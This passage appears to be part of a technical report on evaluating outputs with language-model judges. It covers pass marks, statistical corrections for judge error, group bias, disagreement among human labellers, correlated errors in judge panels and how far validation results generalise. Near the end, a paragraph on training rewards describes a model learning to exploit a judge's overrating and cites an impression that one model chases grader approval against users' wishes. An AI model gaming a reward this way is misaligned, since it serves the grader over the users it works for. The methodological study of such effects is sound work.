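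A fixed pass mark can become stricter or more lenient if the judge changes. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) tested language models on German law exams with a pass mark set by federal regulation, equivalent to 50 of 100 raw points. This threshold is very transparent, but the regulation was written for human examiners, and a 50 from a model judge may not represent the same quality of work. On about 580 published exam cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 51.5 points and passed 50% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 44.6 and passed 26%. This difference suggests that a judge seven points harsher might have cut Sonnet's pass rate by about half.

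An evaluator can keep the advantages of a fixed threshold by fixing the standard of quality and letting the pass mark change with the judge. A store could publish a set of example answers that people have judged to be just good enough, and a rule for deriving the pass mark from the judge's scores for them. Whenever the judge changed, the store would score the examples again and recalculate the pass mark. Developers would still know the standard in advance, and the store couldn't adjust it to favour particular apps.

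The store could also list a fixed share of the apps, such as the top half. If the judge were equally harsh to every app, its harshness would then not affect which ones are listed. But a bias against one kind of app still could, and the store would list half the apps even if all of them were bad.

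## Correcting scores with human labels and several judges

A pass rate reflects the judge's errors as well as the quality of the outputs. If people label some of the same outputs, an evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the pass rate. The correction makes the overall rate more accurate but doesn't show which outputs the judge got wrong.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

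Suppose a judge passes 62% of a travel app's answers, and the evaluator wants to know what share are truly good. Let p be the observed pass rate and θ the true one. The judge's true positive rate, q1, is the share of good answers it passes. Its true negative rate, q0, is the share of bad answers it fails, so it wrongly passes a share of 1 − q0 of the bad answers. Together these give

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

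Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If q1 is 0.90 and q0 is 0.70, then

θ = (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.53

We can check this with 1,000 answers, 533 good and 467 bad. The judge passes 480 of the good ones and 140 of the bad ones, or 620 in total.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that the direction of the error depends on the true pass rate. This judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it. It also makes improvements look smaller, because a 10-point rise in the true rate raises the observed rate by only 6 points.

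The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by J removes the bias but magnifies random error. With a J of 0.6, a chance error of 3 points in the observed rate becomes 5 points in the corrected one. The corrected rate can even be negative. An observed rate of 25% would give −8%, which Lee and colleagues would report as 0.

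The method also works for scores with several levels, but it needs many more error rates. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge can mistake each true score for any of the four others, so there are 20 rates to estimate. If some levels are too rare for reliable estimates, the evaluator can merge them.

### Subtracting the judge's mean error

Another method is to measure how far the judge's average result differs from people's and subtract the difference. Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of the app's answers and pass 107, while the judge passes 124 of the same answers. The judge's pass rate is 8.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 62% gives 53.5%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It also works for ordinary scores, as in the offset calibration of the Portuguese essays.

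Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the error-rate formula and with a tuned version:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 is the same as subtracting the mean error, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The tuned version uses the value that gives the narrowest interval, about 0.53 in this example. The table shows the margins of error that their variance formulas give for the travel app, with 200 labelled answers and 1,000 others scored only by the judge.

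| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Subtracting the mean error | ±6.7 points |
| Subtracting the mean error, tuned | ±5.7 points |
| Error-rate formula | ±10.2 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, subtracting the mean error always gives a narrower interval than the error-rate formula if both use the same random calibration sample and the judge is imperfect. The error-rate formula can give the narrower interval if more labels are available for it. Its two rates describe the judge rather than the app, so an evaluator may be able to reuse labels from earlier tests. With about 2,000 labels, the formula's margin in this example would also fall to ±5.7 points.

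The difference was larger on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Chen and colleagues used 10% of the votes (41 to 49) for each of three pairs of models as the calibration sample. The 90% intervals for one model's share of wins were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the error-rate formula, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. But by the usual formula, the human votes in the calibration sample alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges, whose J was only 0.14 to 0.46, hardly helped.

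Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be before the error-rate formula gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers and can score an unlimited number of them, it must be right at least 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the formula is more precise only for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

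*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted the tuned method to Amazon's product search. In a test on public data, it used 30 human-labelled queries to estimate the share of relevant products among the top four results. Adding 300 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.45 points, but with 60,000 judged queries it was 4.45 again. In theory, extra queries can't make this kind of estimate less precise, so the reversal may come from chance or a poor choice of λ. Either way, the model's judgements didn't replace many human ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

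### How a pooled correction can widen a gap between groups

A correction can increase bias if the judge's error rates differ between groups. Suppose half of the progressive essays and half of the conservative essays deserve to pass. The judge is lenient with progressive essays (q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.80) and strict with conservative ones (q1 = 0.80, q0 = 0.95). An evaluator who pools the calibration essays from both sides estimates both rates at 0.875.

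| | Progressive essays | Conservative essays |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's pass rate | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Corrected with pooled rates | 60% | 40% |
| Corrected with separate rates | 50% | 50% |

For the progressive essays, the pooled correction is (0.575 + 0.875 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.60. This correction treats the 15-point gap as real and widens it to 20 points by dividing by a J of 0.75. Subtracting the pooled mean error would leave the gap at 15 points, because the judge's errors of +7.5 and −7.5 points average to zero.

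Estimating separate rates solves the problem but requires more human labels. With 100 labelled essays from each side, half of them good, the estimated gap would have a margin of error of about ±12 points, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of other essays. Halving that margin requires four times as many labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. The groups were two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

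| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned mean error, separate samples | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled Gemma's apparent deficit, and its interval still excluded the true value. Using separate error rates avoided this, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The tuned method put the right model ahead but overstated the lead, and the method's interval just missed the true value.

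Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. Evaluators would then have had a warning about the biology result, but the difference can be zero even when the pooled correction is badly wrong, as in the essay example, where J is 0.75 for both sides. Evaluators therefore also need to compare q1 and q0 separately. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

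### What the corrections assume

Subtracting the mean error works only if the calibration sample resembles the outputs being tested. Suppose the travel app's evaluator uses an older sample in which 80% of the answers are good. The judge would pass 78% of that sample, so its mean error would be −2 points, and the corrected rate for the new answers would be 64% instead of 53%. The error-rate formula would still give 53%, because q1 and q0 don't depend on how many answers are good. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the share of good answers differed between the two sets.

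However, the error-rate formula assumes that q1 and q0 stay the same, and they may change if the new answers are longer or their mistakes are harder to spot. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini's true negative rate was 0.74 when Claude Opus 4 competed with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it competed with Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 votes, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately by features that affect the judge, such as length, but this requires more labels.

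An evaluator can test whether an old calibration still works by labelling a few outputs from each new system. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one system to learn how to convert a judge's scores into reference scores, then applied the conversion to four others. The converted scores matched the reference scores on average for three of them. For the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful, the converted scores were 0.31 too high on average. When a system fails this check, they recommend recalibrating or not reporting an absolute score. Because the reference scores came from GPT-5 rather than people, the study shows that the check can detect a shift, but not that the converted scores match human judgement.

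Both corrections also treat the human labels as correct. If the people who label the calibration essays penalise non-native phrasing as much as the judge does, the judge will seem to make no error, and the correction will leave the bias in place. Labellers without that bias would solve this problem, but competent people sometimes disagree about the right label.

### When people disagree about the label

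Suppose 60 of 100 essays are clearly balanced and everyone passes them. The other 40 are contested, and 60% of competent readers would pass each one. If the majority decides, the true pass rate is 100%. If each essay gets its label from one randomly chosen reader, the rate is about 84%. If an essay needs the support of 80% of readers, the rate is 60%. Each is a reasonable definition of the true rate, and the correction formulas don't determine which one to use.

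Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how such cases affect the choice of a judge. They separate three reasons why labels differ. Readers may interpret the text or the question differently, be careless, or find two answers reasonable but have to pick one. For example, a reader may think a sarcastic comment could count as either toxic or harmless. The usual forced choice hides this, so the researchers propose asking for a response set, meaning every answer the reader considers reasonable.

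Requiring a single label can make the better judge look worse. Suppose people and judge A would both accept either "harmless" or "toxic" for a group of comments, but when they have to choose, people usually pick "harmless" and judge A usually picks "toxic". Judge B accepts only "harmless" for the same comments. Judge B will agree with the human labels more often, even though judge A matches people on which labels are acceptable.

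The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. That is the largest difference, so the choice of method will often matter less. The earlier version also warns that prediction-powered inference has the same problem, because it treats one forced choice per output as the correct label.

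Response sets show which cases are ambiguous, but someone still has to decide how to count them, which Guerdan and colleagues treat as a policy decision. For example, a website could remove a comment if at least half of its readers would consider "toxic" a reasonable label. Response sets also don't resolve disagreements where each side is sure of its answer. For political essays, an evaluator can apply the correction once with each party's labels and report both results.

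### Estimating judge effects with a regression

Error rates for separate groups become hard to manage when there are several judges, systems and kinds of text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, proposes a regression that estimates all these effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model the odds that a score is above level j:

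log [P(score above j) / P(score j or below)] = φ − c

φ = average + judge effect + system effect + (judge × system) effect

The regression estimates a boundary c between each level j and the next. The system is the model that wrote the text. The judge effect measures the judge's severity, and the system effect measures the quality of the system's outputs. The last term, which the Rasch model lacks, measures whether a particular judge favours a particular system, such as one from its own family.

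Suppose a person has a 50% chance of giving an essay at least a 4, and a judge's effect is one unit lower than the person's. The judge's chance of giving at least a 4 is 1 / (1 + e) = 27%. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating differences between −0.18 and 0.18 as too small to matter. But at a 50% pass rate, a difference of 0.18 changes the rate by about 4.5 percentage points, which could matter to the developers who fail because of it.

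The regression can also explain why judges and people disagree. In one example, agreement was worse than chance. Removing each judge's and each person's average severity raised agreement substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in severity rather than random scoring. An evaluator could correct differences in severity with an offset, but random disagreement would need a better rubric or more scores.

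An evaluator could test for political bias by replacing "system" with the side an essay supports. A negative judge × side effect for conservative essays would mean the judge marks them down more than people do. Like the Rasch model, the regression needs human scores to separate a shared bias from a difference in quality. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how the method works but provide no evidence about real judges.

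### When several judges help

Adding judges can reduce errors without any human labels, but only errors that the judges don't share. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), but if all three make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Similarly, if three judges' biases shift the scores of conservative essays by −0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 points, the average score shifts by only −0.1, but if all three biases are −0.4, averaging doesn't reduce the bias.

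Kohli measures how much independent information a panel provides. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

He had nine judges from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the same formula for a panel that labels products for online shops, with 21 combinations of model and prompt. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* instead sampled several votes from one judge. The table gives the correlations from the three papers, with effective votes for five samples in the last two rows.

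| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five votes from one Qwen3 judge | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| Five votes from one MiniMax judge | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1 / 0.39 = 2.6 effective votes. Five of Kohli's judges provided 90% as many effective votes as all nine.

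The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Individual judges averaged 67.5% and the best reached 71.8%, so the panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points but the best judge by only 0.2. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A panel can still be the safer choice when an evaluator has no human labels to identify the best judge. The *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its members, so correlated errors don't always cancel the benefit of combining judges.

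Repeated votes from one judge added even less. The smallest Qwen3 model was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It chose between two answers and was wrong more often than right, so voting was unlikely to make it accurate. But panels that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been if their judges' errors were independent.

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors in Kohli's test. The average was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *SynthAVE*, the difference was larger, at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation in Kohli's test from 0.39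 to 0.46. More complex ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the judges' errors were independent.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since people often disagreed about the sentence pairs too. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel provided only 2.7 effective votes. Kohli's tests used fixed labels or choices between two answers, and the correlations between judges' errors may differ when they score open-ended text.

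Unanimous verdicts can be wrong because judges often make the same errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The close agreement between judges of political neutrality is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

An evaluator can correct a panel's pass rate the same way as a single judge's, by treating the majority verdict as one judge's verdict and estimating its q1 and q0 from human labels. This works even if the judges' errors are correlated, because q1 and q0 already include the shared errors.

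Disagreement among the judges can also show where human labels would help most. When Kohli's judges disagreed, their majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so a store could send those cases to people. But it can't then treat the labelled cases as a random sample, because its estimate of the judge's mean error would come mostly from difficult outputs. If people label every disputed output and a random tenth of the unanimous ones, each label on a unanimous output has to count ten times in the correction.

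## How far a score generalises

Human labels show a judge's accuracy only on the kind of output that people labelled. The scope of a score consists of the tasks, users, languages, media (text, images or sound), platform and judge version that this evidence covers.

A claim outside that scope is unsupported, but it may still be true. Nobody has compared LaQual's scores for medical apps with human ratings, and until someone does, we can't say whether it scores them well or badly.

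### What LaQual's validation covers

Wang and colleagues compared the judge with people only on the 12 apps that passed screening, six for each scenario. Each app had three metrics, so the rank correlations of 0.62 for legal apps and 0.60 for travel apps are each based on 18 scores.

The two scenarios come from two of LaQual's ten subcategories, in one store and in Chinese. LaQual also generates new metrics for each kind of app, so it would score a medical app on criteria that no person has tried. The screening narrows the evidence further, because most of the legal apps that remained scored 3 or 4. A store with a minimum standard needs to know how the judge scores bad apps, and these results show little about that.

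Eighteen scores also leave a wide margin of error. The usual approximation for a rank correlation r from n independent items first converts it to

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

and then takes z ± 1.96 × √[1.06 / (n − 3)]. For r = 0.62 and n = 18, this is 0.725 ± 0.521. Converting both ends back gives a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.85, so the true agreement could be weak or strong.

The real interval is wider because the 18 scores come from only six apps. An app with clear output will probably do well on all three metrics, so its second and third scores add less information than scores from new apps. If the 18 scores carry as much information as nine independent ones, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.91, which includes zero, or no agreement.

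Mixing the metrics in one correlation can also hide whether the judge can tell apps apart. Suppose people generally give legal apps a 3 for citations, a 4 for completeness and a 5 for clear terminology. A judge that gave every app those scores would correlate strongly with people, yet it couldn't tell one app from another. To rank apps, a store needs to know whether the judge and people put the six apps in the same order. The paper doesn't report this, and with six apps a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

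The paper's user study is evidence that LaQual is convenient, not that it is accurate. Twelve people rated how much each system helped them compare apps, and LaQual averaged 5.45 out of 7 against 3.30 for the ordinary store. The figures need checking, because 12 whole-number answers can't average 5.45 (a total of 65 gives 5.42 and a total of 66 gives 5.50).

### Physics answers, plots and essays

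A judge's agreement with people can vary greatly within one subject. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark several kinds of physics work. The table shows how well individual judges' rankings matched the human ranking, and how far the average mark from all five was from the human mark, as a share of the available marks.

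| Work and material given to the judge | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers, no solution | 0.61 to 0.69 | 21.6% |
| 1,151 school and textbook answers, no solution | 0.72 to 0.85 | 12.7% |
| The same answers, correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 | 8.3% |
| The same answers, false solution | 0.59 to 0.74 | 31.6% |
| 1,400 plots, scoring scale | 0.84 to 0.91 | 6% to 10% (single judges) |
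| 55 essay scripts, no guidance | −0.01 to 0.15 | 13.4% |
| 55 essay scripts, guidance and graded examples | −0.02 to 0.11 | 3.2% |

Yeadon and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how clearly each task defines a good answer. A calculation has a correct answer and a plot needs sensible axes and labels, while an essay marker has to balance content, argument and style.

The essay result doesn't show that the judges marked essays badly, because the human markers barely agreed either. Two markers' scores correlated at 0.05 on average, and the reliability of a single marker was 0.035. The average of five such markers has a reliability of

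5 × 0.035 / (1 + 4 × 0.035) = 0.15

Even a perfect judge would then be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.39 (√0.15). The claim that these judges can rank physics essays is unsupported, and these labels could hardly have supported it even if it were true.

The spread of quality may also explain part of the difference between tasks. A high correlation is much easier to reach when the material contains obviously good and obviously bad examples. The students' plots averaged 64.3 out of 70, while those from older language models averaged 40.7. In the essays, the two kinds of author had nearly the same average, and individual marks had a standard deviation of only 6 points out of 100. The judges might find it harder to rank plots by students of similar ability.

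Even on short physics questions, judges can share errors that the average doesn't show. Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 school and textbook answers that people had given zero, mostly because a wrong number looked plausible. With the correct solution, there were only two such cases, but the number of answers that people accepted and all five judges rejected rose from nine to 12. In one, the judges rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook's answer was 9.4. A correct solution therefore helps most when only one answer is acceptable, and can make scoring worse when several are.

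The answers to the exam, school and textbook questions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the correlations may not hold for students, who make different mistakes. The judges also saw the code notebook that led up to each plot, which the human markers saw only in a compiled document.

### Professional reports and research proposals

In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested judges on long reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Experts split each task into about 15 to 60 criteria, such as whether a finance report mentions a particular risk to a fund's credit rating. They then recorded whether reports by three models met each criterion, and the judges answered the same yes-or-no questions. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts as an F1 score averaged over the yes and no answers, where 100 is perfect.

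| Judge | Physics | Consulting | Finance | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 90.2 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 69.2 |

Anyone who validated GPT-5 on physics reports and then used it for chemistry would overestimate its accuracy by 22 points. Noisy labels are a less likely explanation here than for the essays, because the experts agreed almost perfectly on a sample of the criteria (kappa of 0.91).

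Judging research ideas is harder for both people and models. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers agree with those choices an estimated 77% of the time.

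The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the choices, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 is only just above chance. The true margin is probably larger, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The test doesn't support the claim that these models match experienced researchers on this task, and for most of them it contradicts the claim. But the labels come from ten people in one field, so the result doesn't show how the models would judge proposals in other fields, such as biology.

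### Do stronger models make better judges?

Very small models are usually poor judges, but the gains from size soon level off. ProfBench's overall score for a judge is its agreement with experts minus a penalty for favouring some models' reports over others. Moving from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-4.1 mini raised this score by 20.8 points, but moving to the full GPT-4.1 added only 0.5. In Meta's Llama family, newer training helped more than size. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters added 0.9 points, while a newer 70-billion version added 3.4.

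A model that is better at a task isn't necessarily better at judging it. GPT-5 wrote the best reports, meeting 65.9% of the weighted criteria, compared with 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini scored higher as a judge, with 78.2 to GPT-5's 76.0. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote much weaker reports (54.9%) but scored 76.7 as a judge with little reasoning. Checking a report against an expert's criterion requires less knowledge than writing the report, so a weaker model can do it well.

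TASTE gives judges no such criterion for each proposal, and general ability helped little there. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite leading on tests of AI agents. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but didn't reliably help the other models. A stronger model is a reasonable first choice as a judge, but it still needs to be tested on the task.

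### Four uses of the same score

The purpose of a score also limits its scope, because different uses tolerate different errors.

| Use | What the judge has to get right | An error that does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rank systems | The order of their averages | Equal harshness towards every system |
| Estimate an average | The average score | Random errors that cancel out |
| Choose the best of several outputs | The order of answers to one request | Harshness that varies between requests |
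| Reward a model in training | Scores for outputs that training has yet to produce | Equal harshness towards every output |

Physics marking provides evidence that a judge can be suitable for one use but not another. When the judges were given a false solution, the combined judges' rank correlation on school and textbook answers fell only from 0.85 to 0.77, but their average error more than doubled. They could still rank the answers fairly well, but their marks were too inaccurate for a teacher to use.

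The essays show the reverse. Graded examples brought the judges' average mark to 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3, and cut their combined error from 13.4 marks to 3.2, but their ranking of the essays remained no better than chance. The small error is less impressive than it looks, because the human averages varied little from essay to essay. Single human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1, so the average of five markers who barely agree has a standard deviation of about 2.9. A judge that gave every essay the overall human average would have been off by only about 2.3 marks.

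A model can agree with experts on single verdicts and still get the average wrong. On ProfBench, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 405B agreed with the experts about equally well (76.4 and 77.0). GPT-4.1 mini's estimate of how many criteria each model's reports met was at most 1.2 points off, while Llama's was 6.1 to 11.5 points too high. Llama's errors were mostly in one direction, so they didn't cancel out in the average.

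To rank systems reliably, a judge must make similar errors for each of them. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's agreement with the experts from 77.3 to 78.4, but the gap between its most and least favourable treatment of the three models' reports grew from 0.6 to 3.0 points. If two models are a point apart, the setting with less reasoning is safer for ranking them, even though its verdicts are slightly worse. Wang, Jung and colleagues combined the two settings and got within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the human-based averages, but they chose the combination using the same reports, so the error may be larger for other models.

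Choosing the best of several answers is difficult because answers to the same request are often similar. If quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves, the expected share of a high score that reflects real quality is

quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 across many apps, it accounts for 1 / 1.25 = 80% of the variance in scores. Among several answers from one app, the standard deviation of quality might be only 0.3, and the share falls to 0.09 / 0.34 = 26%. An answer that scores a point above the others from that app is then only about a quarter of a point better on average.

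TASTE offers some evidence of this problem. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. One cause seems to be that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but someone who used Fable 5 to pick the best of several proposals for one question would be relying on it for this kind of comparison.

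Using scores as a training reward is riskier still, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a judge adds half a point for an invented citation, and 10% of answers contain one. The average score is only 0.05 too high, which a human check could easily miss. If training on the scores raises the share to 90%, the average is 0.45 too high, and labels collected before training no longer reflect the judge's errors. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wants something else. This would be consistent with training on a judge's scores, but it is one commentator's impression and doesn't show the cause.

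### A statement of scope

An evaluation could publish its scope in a short table next to its scores. For LaQual, it might read:

| Item | LaQual |
|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen-32B at temperature zero; exact version not given |
| Tasks | Legal advice and travel planning |
| Outputs | Chinese text from 12 apps that passed screening |
| Platform | Baidu AppBuilder |
| Human standard | Average of 28 experienced app users aged 18 to 50, some with expert knowledge |
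| Agreement | Rank correlations of 0.62 (0.20 to 0.85) and 0.60 (0.16 to 0.84); true intervals wider, because each covers six apps |
| Supported use | A rough guide to the strengths and weaknesses of similar apps |
| Uses without evidence | Ranking apps by final score, setting a pass mark, choosing between answers, training a model |
| Untested conditions | Other kinds of app, languages, stores, media and judge models; political, cultural and social bias |
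| Check again when | The judge, prompt, metrics or type of app changes |

No evidence supports using the final score, because a fifth of it comes from speed and the researchers compared only the content scores with human ratings.

Evaluators can't test every combination of app type, language and judge version. Ten kinds of app, three languages and two judge versions make 60 combinations, and 50 human-rated answers for each would require 3,000 ratings even with one rater per answer. Evaluators therefore have to extrapolate, but they can give reasons for doing so. Extending LaQual from travel plans to event plans is more plausible than extending it to medical advice, where a fluent answer can be dangerously wrong.

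They can then collect human ratings where the extrapolation is weakest or a mistake would do the most harm. If the correlation in a new setting is 0.6, rating 50 independent answers gives an interval of about 0.38 to 0.76, and rating 200 narrows it to about 0.50 to 0.68. A store could start with 50 medical answers and keep the scores private until it has the result.
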